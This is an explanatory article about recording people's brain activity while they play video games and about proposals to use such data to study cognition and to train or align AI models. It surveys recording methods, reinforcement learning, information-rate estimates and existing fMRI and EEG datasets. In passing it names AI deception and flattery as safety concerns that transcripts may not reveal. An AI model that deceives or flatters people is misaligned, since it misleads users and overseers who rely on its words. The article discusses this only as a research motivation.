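# Recording brain activity during video games to study higher cognition and ethical behaviour in people and AI models

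## What does it mean to pair brain recordings with game play?

In one kind of neuroscience experiment, a volunteer lies in a brain scanner and plays *Super Mario Bros.*, the 1985 Nintendo game in which a plumber runs to the right, jumps over gaps and avoids enemies. The volunteer holds a plastic controller with no electronics or magnetic metal, because the scanner is a very strong magnet. A computer logs each button press while the scanner takes an image of the brain every 1.5 seconds.

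The game contains no randomness, so the same button presses from the same starting point always produce the same pictures. Researchers therefore store only the presses and replay them later to recover every frame the volunteer saw, at sixty frames a second. They then align this full record of what the volunteer saw and did in time with the brain images, which gives them a paired neural and behavioural dataset.

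A game log or a brain recording is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the player stops short of a pit, waits half a second and then jumps. The log gives the timing to a sixtieth of a second, but the player may have been planning the jump, hesitating after an earlier death or watching an enemy on the far side. The brain images show activity rising in some region, but without the log nobody can tell whether the pit, the enemy or something outside the game set it off. With both, a researcher can compare brain activity at all the moments when the player waited at a pit with activity at all the moments when the player ran straight on. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes a similar point, that researchers who have only behaviour must infer the brain activity behind it, whereas paired data measure that activity directly.

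Brain recordings are "direct" only in a limited sense. Existing methods measure physical traces of neurons' activity, not thoughts themselves, and each blurs those traces in its own way.

### What the recording methods pick up

Neurons signal electrically, and active neurons receive more blood. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) divides methods of recording brain activity into those that measure the brain's electrical or magnetic fields and those that measure changes in its blood supply.

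Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method in the Mario example, measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When a patch of brain works harder, it receives more oxygen-rich blood than it can use, as Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues (2018) explain in *The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy*. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, responds differently to a magnetic field depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. fMRI covers the whole brain in millimetre detail, including structures deep inside it, but its timing is poor. The signal peaks three to six seconds after the neural activity, according to Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) in *Brain-computer interface*, and a faster scanner helps only to a limited extent because blood flow itself responds slowly. In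 Mario, a single image spans about ninety frames, and the player may be two obstacles further on by the time the response to one jump has peaked. Researchers can partly separate the overlapping responses because the game log records when everything happened.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The currents come mostly from pyramidal neurons, which lie side by side in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so their tiny contributions add up. A measurable signal sums the activity of millions of synapses. EEG tracks the timing of brain activity to about a millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal, and quite different arrangements of activity in the brain can produce the same pattern on the scalp. Muscle and eye movements also contaminate the recording, which is a problem when the person is playing a game.

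Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks blood oxygen, as fMRI does, but with light. A cap shines near-infrared light through the scalp and skull, and detectors about three centimetres from each source measure how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so changes in the returning light show changes in oxygen. The cap is silent, and two people can each wear one while they play face to face. *Introduction to fNIRS*, a course from the Society for Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy, explains that the light reaches only the outermost cortex. No cap can record from the amygdala or the hippocampus, deep structures involved in fear and in memory.

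Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of this blurring, and their signal-to-noise ratio is ten to a hundred times higher than that of scalp EEG. Surgeons implant them in people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. Large contacts record from a few millimetres of cortex, and fine wires can record single neurons (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*). But electrode placement depends on the patient's illness. In *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning*, a study with patients in Grenoble and Lyon, doctors chose the sites on clinical grounds alone. Coverage is therefore patchy and differs from one patient to the next. Epileptic activity can also contaminate the signal.

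The table compares the four methods. The resolutions for the first three come from *Introduction to fNIRS*, except for the fMRI delay, which comes from Jain and colleagues. The spatial figures for implanted electrodes come from Stockart and colleagues, and the electrodes' timing is based on the 512 or 1,024 readings a second in the French recordings.

| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main limit for a study of play |
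|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | 1–3 mm | An image every 0.5–2 s; response peaks 3–6 s late | The player lies still in a scanner about as loud as a lawnmower |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Several cm | About 1 ms | Movement and muscle activity disturb the signal |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | 2–3 cm | A reading every 0.01–0.1 s; response 2–6 s late | Nothing deeper than 1–2 cm below the scalp |
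| Electrodes inside the skull | Voltage on or in the brain | 3–5 mm for large contacts, 0.05–0.2 mm for microelectrodes | 1–2 ms | Surgical patients only, with patchy coverage |

The choice depends a lot on the game. A delay of several seconds is awkward when the player presses a button every few hundred milliseconds, but it matters much less when the player spends a minute deciding whether to keep a promise.

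### What a network's representation is

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives useful answers.

A typical small network for playing video games takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list, and the list it produces for a given screen is that layer's representation of the situation. Which situations get similar lists matters more than the individual numbers, which rarely mean much. An early layer may give similar lists to two screens with the same background, while a later layer in a well-trained network may give similar lists to two screens that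 look nothing alike but both call for a jump. The network learns these groupings during training, so one that has learned to name objects in photographs and one that has learned to win a game may represent the same screen quite differently.

Neuroscientists use the word "representation" in the same way for the brain. It means the pattern of activity across a region, for instance across the many small cubes into which an fMRI image divides it. A person and a network can be compared because each yields a list of numbers when shown the same screen.

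### Learning to play by reward

Many of the artificial neural networks that researchers compare with players' brain activity learned their game by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a program called an agent observes the state of the game, takes an action, and receives a reward, such as a change in the score. The agent gradually shifts toward actions that bring more reward, without being shown the right moves. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

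The difficulty is that good moves often pay off late. RL deals with this through the Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the definition:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, π the policy and *r*<sub>t</sub> the reward *t* steps from now. 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones (*Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games*, 2025).

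Suppose walking right earns 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards, while jumping earns 10 points two steps later. The discount factor γ sets how patient the agent is, meaning how much it values later rewards. With γ at 0.9, jumping has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1, compared with 1 for walking, so the agent prefers to jump. With γ at 0.3, the Q-value of jumping falls to 0.9, so the agent prefers to walk in the same game.

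In a game with only a few situations, a program could keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each situation. A video game has too many possible screens for such a table. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Wierstra, Riedmiller and their co-authors described a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates these values from the raw pixels. *Back to Basics* (2018), a later paper on Atari games, summarises the method: the network produces one estimate for each possible action, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate.

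The network's weights start out random, so its first estimates are useless. After each action, training compares the network's estimate with a better one, which is the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action on the next screen. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Successive screens are nearly identical, but most methods for training networks assume independent examples. Experience replay addresses this by storing past moments of play and training on random draws from them. When the developers switched it off, performance fell severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

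By 2015, a DQN that received only the pixels and the score could play 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional games tester. Many later systems adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values, but the DQN remains convenient for neuroscience because it is small, receives much the same picture as the player, and also has to turn that picture into a button press.

### Theory of mind

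Mario's enemies follow fixed patterns, and a player can beat them without wondering what they know. Playing with or against other people requires theory of mind, which means inferring what someone else believes, wants or intends. People do this all day, for example when a colleague pats her coat pockets by the door and you realise that she thinks her keys are there, although you saw them slide under the desk. You predict what she will do next from her false belief rather than from where the keys are.

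Such inferences can be nested, as in Mineault and colleagues' example of working out "what will she think that he thinks". A poker player who bluffs makes a similar inference, since the bluff depends on what the opponent will take the bet to mean.

### The proposal and its three aims

Researchers have already recorded people's brain activity as they played Mario and other simple games. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how neuroscience might help make AI safe, suggests a more ambitious version using open-ended, complex games that call on cooperation, theory of mind and ethical behaviour. It suggests recording each person for ten hours or more, because brain recordings are noisy, and choosing games that people enjoy and that have served as challenges for AI. The candidates include Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build in an open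 world of blocks; Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayals among European powers; Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own; and poker. The survey also mentions text adventures like those in the Machiavelli benchmark, which tests whether AI agents behave unethically in pursuit of their goals.

Of the first four games, only Minecraft was created as a video game. Diplomacy, Hanabi and poker began as tabletop games, but they belong here because people can play them on a screen while software logs every move, every visible card and, in Diplomacy, every message between players. Pairing brain recordings with game play depends on that log. Using a screen also lets people play inside a scanner, where they couldn't sit at a card table.

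The recordings could serve three separate aims, which are easy to confuse. One is to understand people. For example, a researcher could use the recordings to find out which brain regions track a partner's beliefs during a game of Hanabi. This would not require an AI model.

A different aim is to compare models with people. Researchers give a model the same game situations that the player faced and measure how closely its internal activity tracks the player's brain activity. They use the recording only for this comparison, not to change the model. A close match would be evidence that the model and the player represent the game in related ways, but it would not show that the model plays well or fairly.

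The last aim is to use the recordings to train models. Researchers would train a network further so that its internal activity becomes more like the brain's. The hope in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* is that the model would then learn how people reach decisions as well as what they decide. Researchers would have to judge success by the model's later behaviour, including in situations that no recording covered.

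A dataset can serve one of these aims and fail another. *Cognitive Dark Matter* concedes that ordinary AI research may fix the weaknesses of current models before neuroscience has much effect, but says the data would still be worth having for the study of human thought. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet predict how much brain data it would take to train a model.

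## Why record the brain, and why during games?

Keeping a game log costs almost nothing, but an hour of fMRI requires a dedicated room, a technician and refrigerant for the magnet. Anyone who wants to record players' brains therefore has to explain what the log leaves out and why that information is worth paying for. The fullest attempts to do so are two papers with the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault as lead author, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026, revised August 2026).

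### Training on the steps as well as the answer

Most AI models learn from things people have produced, such as text, labels on pictures and choices between two answers. A model can learn to reproduce these without working the way a person does. In a classic example, an image classifier labels a cow on a beach as a camel because sandy backgrounds were a good guide to camels in its training pictures.

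Developers discourage such shortcuts with process supervision, which means training the model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer. Suppose a model solving an equation makes two mistakes that cancel out. Because its final answer is right, training on answers alone would reinforce both mistakes, whereas training on steps would correct them. The method has improved mathematical reasoning in language models, but somebody has to write out or check the steps, which is tedious and expensive. For many decisions, such as a driver's swerve to avoid an accident, nobody can write out the steps.

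Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could fill this gap, because brain activity reflects a decision as it forms. They expect the recordings to help most with judgements that are hard to label, such as moral ones, with skills that people can't explain, and with cases where someone's inner state may not match their behaviour. Deceit and flattery are examples that matter a lot for AI safety, and a transcript may not reveal them because a manipulative compliment can look identical to an honest one.

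To learn what deceit looks like in a brain recording, researchers need examples where they already know the person was deceiving someone, but the reason for recording the brain was that behaviour supposedly can't reveal this. Games partly solve this problem. Poker software records every player's cards, so researchers can mark each large bet on a weak hand as a probable bluff, even though the opponent could only guess. Researchers still can't tell from the log whether the player felt bad about bluffing.

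Mineault and colleagues write that brain data would be worth collecting if it provides information that behaviour can't, or if it provides more information per dollar than behaviour does. They don't claim that it is generally better than behavioural data.

### Ten bits a second

Bits provide a unit for comparing information per dollar. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one letter from 32 equally likely ones answers five such questions, so a person who picks two letters a second transmits 10 bits a second. Mineault and colleagues use as their benchmark an estimate that many kinds of overt behaviour transmit at most about 10 bits a second.

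They then looked at how many bits per second researchers had extracted from the brain. Their figures come from brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into letters, words or cursor movements. The table gives a selection.

| Recording method | What the decoder recovered | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes inside the skull | Speech | 8.69 and 13.33 (two studies) |
| Electrodes inside the skull | Cursor movements | 8.00 |
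| Electrodes inside the skull | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Which image the person saw | 3.24 |
| EEG with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| EEG without them | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movement | 0.087 |
| fNIRS | A choice among three options | 0.078 |

Implanted electrodes reach the benchmark, and the best fMRI result is within a factor of two of it. The highest number in the table comes from an EEG experiment and is less impressive than it looks, because the recording reveals where the person is looking, which an eye tracker could do more cheaply. In this kind of experiment, targets on a screen flicker at different rates, and the visual parts of the brain follow the rate of whichever target the person is looking at. Mineault and colleagues consider such results less relevant to training AI.

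They also doubt that fMRI datasets can grow much, because each extra hour of scanning is so expensive, so they treat fMRI as a way to test the idea. For larger datasets they look to electrodes in or on the brain and to functional ultrasound, which images blood flow with sound waves. Ultrasound's information rate is very low so far, but it comes from a tiny volume of brain, and a larger field of view should raise it. A thin film of microelectrodes laid on the brain's surface had reached 45 bits a second for visual images, though not yet in people.

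The benchmark is lenient. Mineault and colleagues also cite an estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second across a wide range of languages. A player who talks through each move would therefore supply information at almost four times the benchmark rate, and recording it would require only a microphone.

The 2026 paper proposes an initial target of about 500 hours of recordings. At 10 bits a second, that would yield 2.25 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. At the fNIRS rate, it would yield 17.5 kilobytes, or about 3,000 words of plain text, whereas developers train large language models on trillions of words.

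The 2.25 megabytes is only part of the information in the recording, because a decoding rate measures how much of one particular message, such as the intended letter, one particular decoder recovered. The same brain activity may also reflect surprise, effort or doubt, which a spelling decoder ignores. The raw files are far larger. An fMRI scanner that takes an image every 1.5 seconds produces 1.2 million images in 500 hours, and if each image holds 100,000 two-byte measurements, they fill 240 gigabytes. Much of that is noise, or repeats what neighbouring points and successive images already show. Nobody knows the useful amount, but it lies between 2.25 megabytes and 240 gigabytes.

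The decoding rate can also make a recording look more useful than it is. A speech decoder recovers the words a person is trying to say, which is valuable if the person is paralysed but adds nothing if they can speak. A recording of a Minecraft player could yield more than 10 bits a second and still be worthless if all those bits encoded button presses that the log already contains. One bit a minute would be worth having if it showed whether a Diplomacy player meant to keep a promise. The benchmark helps with the question of cost, but the case for recording depends mostly on whether brain recordings contain information that behaviour doesn't, and the benchmark is nearly irrelevant to that.

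### Abilities that leave few traces

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and colleagues use the title phrase for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their candidates are metacognition (keeping track of how well you are doing and what you are bad at), cognitive flexibility (dropping a strategy when the rules change), lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (leaping from puzzling observations to a new explanation), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

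Mineault and colleagues give several reasons why these abilities leave so little evidence. Self-monitoring mostly happens in private. A flash of insight happens once, so researchers can't record it repeatedly. People work out each other's feelings when they are together, and little of that exchange ends up online. AI developers train models on what does end up online, and Mineault and colleagues think this explains why models can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems easier.

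Their main example is a small programming job. They asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) ten times each to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces but often set up impossible positions, such as Black already being in check on White's turn. The program already included a chess library that could have caught the error. In separate sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the researchers repeatedly pointed out the failures but couldn't get it to change its approach. They write that a novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would have checked that the puzzles worked.

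The revised paper adds a broader comparison of how success declines as tasks get longer. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI models can complete, and fits this curve:

$$S(t) = 0.8^{(t/t_{80})^k}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *t*<sub>80</sub> is the length at which that chance is 80%. The exponent *k* describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. If *k* is 1, the risk stays constant, and the chance of completing a task ten times as long as *t*<sub>80</sub> is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Mineault and colleagues estimate *k* at about 0.68 for current language models and 0.36 for people, which would give success rates of 34% and 60% on that longer task.

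The difference may arise because people notice their mistakes and recover from them. But the human estimate rests on only two success rates, about 50% on 90-minute tasks and about 20% on 16-hour tasks. Averaging over testers of very different skill would also flatten the curve, even if none of them caught a mistake.

### Do the examples still hold?

The chess example is already out of date. Mineault and colleagues warned that the fault might be fixed by the time anyone read about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The older models' failure on a small web page is little evidence about the newer ones.

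Abductive reasoning looks like an even weaker example of what AI lacks. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

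The claim about metacognition has better support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. As in the chess failure, the models didn't judge their own work well.

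In mathematics, AI already seems to have gained one of the missing abilities without help from neuroscience. That weakens the case for recording brains to train models, although a machine's success at algebra doesn't explain how a person has an insight.

### What the long recordings cover

Mineault and colleagues also collected the tasks used in 21 intensive neuroimaging datasets and sorted them with a scheme that ranks mental abilities by how far AI has mastered them. Vision and language comprehension are in the top tier, planning, decision-making and working memory are in the middle, and theory of mind, empathy and cognitive flexibility are at the bottom. The long recordings mostly used tasks from the top tier.

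The researchers ran the same analysis on studies from the rest of neuroscience. They used a language model to sort a large collection of published brain-imaging studies and about 12,000 neuroscience preprints from 2025. Many of these studies dealt with abilities in the lower two tiers, but they were typically small and short, and each tested a single hypothesis. There are recordings of many hours of one person's brain activity while looking at pictures or listening to stories, but long recordings of people reasoning about one another are much harder to find.

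AI mastered vision and language because developers trained models on the enormous supply of pictures and text on the internet, not because neuroscientists had recorded the brain activity involved. Neuroscientists had a practical reason to study looking and listening, because people can do both while lying still in a scanner. The survey therefore identifies a gap in the data for studying human thought, but it doesn't show that filling the gap would improve an AI model.

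### Where the 500 hours come from

Mineault and colleagues base the 500-hour target on three datasets that many other scientists have reused: the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, and two large sets of recordings from mice. From these they judge that about 500 hours of accessible, well-labelled data is enough for a dataset to be widely reused. Fifty people playing for ten hours each would reach the target, as would ten people playing for fifty hours each. The second option is demanding but possible, since the Courtois NeuroMod project has already recorded volunteers watching roughly fifty hours of the sitcom *Friends*.

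Mineault and colleagues present the 500 hours as a test to run before anyone pays for much more. Nobody derived the figure from how much data a model needs. To do that, researchers would want a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model improves as its training data grows. Developers of language models use such laws to plan, but none exists yet for brain data.

A theoretical start does exist. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out what a scaling law would look like in a deliberately simple case, where both the brain's responses and the right answers depend linearly on the input. They define an exchange rate ρ between brain data and ordinary training examples:

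$$\varepsilon(n_B, n_T) = \varepsilon(0,\ n_T + \rho\, n_B)$$

The left side is the error of a model trained on *n*<sub>T</sub> labelled examples and *n*<sub>B</sub> brain responses. The right side is the error of a model trained with extra labelled examples instead of brain responses. If ρ is 0.5, two brain responses reduce the error as much as one labelled example.

In this setting the brain recording helps by showing what to ignore. If a player's brain doesn't respond to the clouds in the background, a model can guess that the clouds don't matter and spend its limited examples on the rest of the screen. The help runs out, however. As both kinds of data grow, the total value of the brain data, counted in labelled examples, levels off at

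$$v_T^{\infty} = \frac{\sigma_y^2\,(d_x-d_\ell)^2}{d_x\,m^2}$$

where σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup> is the noise in the labels, *d*<sub>x</sub> the number of dimensions in the input, and *d*<sub>ℓ</sub> the number of dimensions in the brain activity that the recording captures. The most important term for anyone planning an experiment is *m*, the misalignment, which measures how much of what the task depends on is missing from the recorded activity. Halving *m* quadruples the ceiling, so a better choice of game or brain region could be worth more than a longer recording.

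Cost makes the result less encouraging. Lewis and colleagues simulated a simplified version of fMRI with settings that favour brain data. When a brain response cost 20 times as much as a label from a human worker, the best plan was to buy no brain data. They conclude that brain data is worth collecting only under narrow conditions, and then as a small supplement. Real brains and games are far from linear, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But the diminishing returns fit a plan to start with a modest dataset, and they are a reason to doubt that success with 500 hours would justify collecting 50,000.

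### What games add

Psychologists have measured self-control, memory and flexibility without games for decades, using short laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, for instance, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. Such tasks are easy to repeat and analyse, but most people wouldn't willingly do one for ten hours.

*Using games to understand the mind* (Allen, Brändle, Botvinick and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for using games in research. People play because they want to, so they try harder and keep going for longer. They also use what they already know. A newcomer assumes that keys open doors and that fire is dangerous, much as people rely on old knowledge in unfamiliar situations outside the laboratory. Many laboratory tasks use abstract shapes and arbitrary rules to exclude that knowledge.

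Motivation affects data quality as well as recruitment. *From Players to Participants* (Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues, 2026), a review of games built or borrowed for research, cites evidence that performance worsens during tedious tasks as people get bored, even under good laboratory conditions. That would be a serious problem for a recording that needs many hours from each person.

The best-known example of what games can do for research is *Sea Hero Quest*, a mobile game about steering a small boat. The player studies a map showing several checkpoints, then has to find them by tapping left or right. The game sends the boat's path to a server. Over 4.3 million people played between April 2016 and April 2019, and researchers have data from more than 50 million plays, according to *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance*.

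Salouhou and colleagues estimate that one full-time doctoral student would have needed 500 years to test four million people in a laboratory for 15 minutes each. This would have cost €40 million in payments to participants, at €10 each, and €25 million in salary. One co-author of the review co-founded the studio that made the game, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Four million 15-minute sessions add up to a million hours of play, 2,000 times the proposed target for brain recordings.

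A sample that large lets researchers study questions they couldn't study in a laboratory. *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate* reports that navigation ability declines steadily with age, that a country's GDP predicts how well its people navigate, and that economic disparities between countries predict the size of men's advantage over women. Other research found that scores in the game also reflect how well people find their way in real places.

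*Little Alchemy 2* provides a different kind of evidence because it was already a commercial game. Players combine simple elements to make new ones, such as earth and water to make mud, and then combine the results. Brändle and colleagues analysed the logs of 29,493 players in a study published in 2023. According to *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, they found that players tended to make elements that opened up further combinations. Psychologists call this seeking empowerment, which means trying to increase what you can do next. Most earlier computational studies of exploration gave people only a few situations and actions, which made such a strategy hard to detect.

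Both projects are good evidence for using games, but weaker evidence for recording brains, because neither needed brain recordings. The researchers inferred a preference for future possibilities from which elements people combined, even though hidden motives like this are supposed to be hard to infer from behaviour. With enough players and a good model of their choices, behaviour can reveal more than it seems to. Mineault and colleagues recognise this, and want very large behavioural studies and methods such as eye tracking or asking people to think aloud, as well as paired brain recordings.

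### What games cost the experimenter

In a game, unlike in a laboratory task, people can go through different sequences of events. In *Reason to Play* (2026), a study that compared AI models with the brain activity of people learning simple video games, 21 people started the same level of a puzzle game called *Bait*. By the fifth action, 14 of them had made a sequence of moves that nobody else had made. Because so few players ever face the same situation, researchers can't simply average brain activity across them.

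Games also use several abilities at once. A player in that study might have to plan a route, remember which tiles are dangerous and react to a moving enemy, all within 60 seconds. When a model predicted brain activity well on one of the games, the researchers couldn't tell which of these abilities was responsible. The same problem would affect a recording meant to isolate theory of mind, since a Diplomacy player guessing an ally's intentions is also reading, planning and remembering the map.

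Custom levels could restore some control. A researcher might build two versions of a Minecraft task that differ only in whether a partner can see where the player has hidden something, then compare brain activity between them. Laboratory tasks also don't always isolate the ability they are meant to test. Lu and Barbour (2026), in *pixelLOG*, cite evidence that many standard tests of mental control may measure little beyond how quickly people take in information.

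Differences in gaming experience create another problem. Salouhou and colleagues describe a study of a game called *Tunnel Runner*, in which people who seldom played games did as well as regular players on simple tests of reaction time. On harder tasks, such as switching between rules or holding back a response, their data were less precise and less valid. A low score might therefore reflect unfamiliarity with games rather than poor self-control. Experience would affect brain recordings more subtly, because an experienced Minecraft player does by habit what a beginner has to think about. Two people can therefore make identical moves while their brain activity is quite different. A beginner may also become an experienced player over ten hours.

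The samples are large but not representative. People choose to play, they need a phone and an internet connection, and most stop within a month, which leaves mainly enthusiasts. Only a couple of African countries had enough *Sea Hero Quest* players for the analysis. Still, the usual samples in psychology are even less representative. Salouhou and colleagues cite a finding that 96% of participants in psychology studies came from countries with 12% of the world's population.

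A brain-recording project would keep the motivation that games provide but have far fewer participants than large behavioural studies. Fifty volunteers who enjoy strategy games and are willing to spend ten hours each in a scanner are an unusual group. If millions of people have already played the same game, researchers can use their behavioural data to check whether the fifty play like everyone else. This is one attraction of the shortcut that Mineault and colleagues propose, which is to start by recording brains during games that cognitive scientists have already studied on a large scale, such as chess, *Sea Hero Quest* and Diplomacy.

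Recording the brain during games would also allow a direct test of whether brain data are worth the expense. Researchers could collect detailed logs, eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity in the same game, then measure how much the brain activity added to the rest. Improving on button presses alone would be weak evidence for brain recording, because behavioural data can include much more than that. Lu and Barbour have released free software that logs a Minecraft player's position, direction of view and the block in the player's line of sight 20 or more times a second, for many players at once. Simple judgements can also serve as process supervision. In work that Mineault and colleagues describe, people judged which images were most alike, and vision models trained further on data derived from those judgements coped better with unfamiliar images.

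## Which recordings exist, and what would the proposed one need?

Neuroscientists have already recorded well over a hundred hours of brain activity during video games, mostly from people playing alone in an fMRI scanner. The proposal needs recordings from games that involve other people, and far fewer of those exist.

### People playing alone

For a dataset from 2023, Momchil Tomov and colleagues recorded 32 people learning games they had never seen. Each person played six games on a small grid. The objects differed only in colour, so players couldn't tell by looking which was a key and which was an enemy. Each game had nine levels of 60 seconds. Players who won or lost restarted the same level until the time ran out, then moved on whether or not they had solved it. Later levels introduced new interactions between objects, so people kept learning. According to *Reason to Play*, players solved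 75% of the levels overall, from 49% in *Plaque Attack* to 93% in *Zelda*.

*Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports six scanning runs of 566 seconds each, with an image every two seconds. Each person's visit lasted two and a half hours but produced only about 57 minutes of data.

*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026), a study at TU Dresden, examined quick reactions instead of rule learning. Its 23 volunteers played three Atari games: the shooting game *Space Invaders*, the racing game *Enduro*, and *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They played each game on a separate day, practising for 35 minutes in a mock scanner and then playing for another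 35 in the real one. They earned €10 an hour plus a bonus based on their score. The screen showed each game in grey at 84 by 84 pixels, the same coarse picture that a DQN receives. This makes the comparison between person and network fairer, but it makes the games less like those people play at home.

In 2018, Courtois NeuroMod, the Montreal project that recorded people watching *Friends*, signed up just six volunteers to be scanned for at least five years. Five of them played 22 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* for about 15 hours each. They first worked through the levels in order, with as many attempts as they needed, and then practised them in random order, with one attempt at a time. The project's documentation, *Datasets*, also describes a set in which four people played three levels of the ninja game *Shinobi III* for about ten hours each. They practised the same levels at home, and the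 project kept the logs of that practice as a separate dataset.

| Dataset | People | Recorded play | Games | Method | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | 32 | 57 minutes each, 30 hours in total | Six rule-learning games each | fMRI, an image every 2 s | Raw data public |
| Dresden | 23 (22 for *Space Invaders*) | 35 minutes per game, 40 hours in total | *Breakout*, *Space Invaders*, *Enduro* | fMRI, an image every 1 s | Unclear |
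| Courtois Mario | 5 | About 15 hours each, 75 in total | *Super Mario Bros.* | fMRI, an image every 1.5 s | Free for some volunteers, registration for the rest |
| Courtois Shinobi | 4 | About 10 hours each, 40 in total | *Shinobi III* | fMRI, an image every 1.5 s | As for Mario |

The first three datasets total about 145 hours, or 29% of the 500 hours that Mineault and colleagues propose as a first milestone. Adding *Shinobi* brings the total to about 185 hours.

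More recordings are coming from Montreal. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) reports 48 hours of scanned video games per person, including two further Mario sets. The total for the six people is below 288 hours because not everyone played every game. Even 288 hours, added to the 70 from the other two groups, would be well short of 500.

The Courtois project passed 500 hours of fMRI long ago if all scanner activities are counted. It collected 197 hours per person, so the four people it scanned most often account for nearly 800 hours alone. Much of that time went on films, television and standard laboratory tasks. A single well-funded laboratory can therefore record 500 hours in total, although it may take years and collect less than planned. Courtois NeuroMod (2022) originally aimed for 500 hours from each person.

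The content of the recordings is a bigger problem than their length. Some of Tomov's games involve guiding computer-controlled characters, but none of these datasets includes a second human player whose beliefs the first has to work out, and players never have the chance to keep or break a promise.

EEG recordings of solo play exist too. In November 2025 the IT University of Copenhagen released the *Atari Games Challenge Pilot Dataset*, in which 19 people each played a tutorial and three Atari games while wearing 63 electrodes. The dataset is small, but it is a useful template. It stores the EEG, the player's gaze, the console's memory and a questionnaire about each game together in a standard format, and anyone may use it for any purpose.

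### How to record a game in a scanner

The Courtois team built its magnet-safe controller from 3D-printed plastic and optical fibres, which carry button presses out of the scanner as light. The Dresden team used a simpler box with four buttons in a curved row, two for each hand. Four buttons are enough to steer, fire and brake, but Minecraft players also have to look around, jump, dig, build and manage their materials. A scanner version would therefore need simpler controls or a more elaborate controller.

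The Courtois games run on an emulator, a program that imitates an old console. It replays the logged button presses and gives researchers the console's memory at each frame. The memory holds the state of the game, so software can mark when an enemy dies or the player loses health without anyone watching the footage. The *Shinobi* files include labels for both events.

Button presses alone are enough to replay Mario, but not a three-player networked game of Minecraft. To rebuild what one player saw, researchers would also need the other players' actions, any random events and the exact version of the game, which an update could change. Saving the screens themselves is safer, and the Dresden team did this 45 times a second. At 84 by 84 grey pixels, the images take up about 1.1 gigabytes an hour before compression. A full-colour modern game would need far more space, though ordinary video compression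 would reduce the size.

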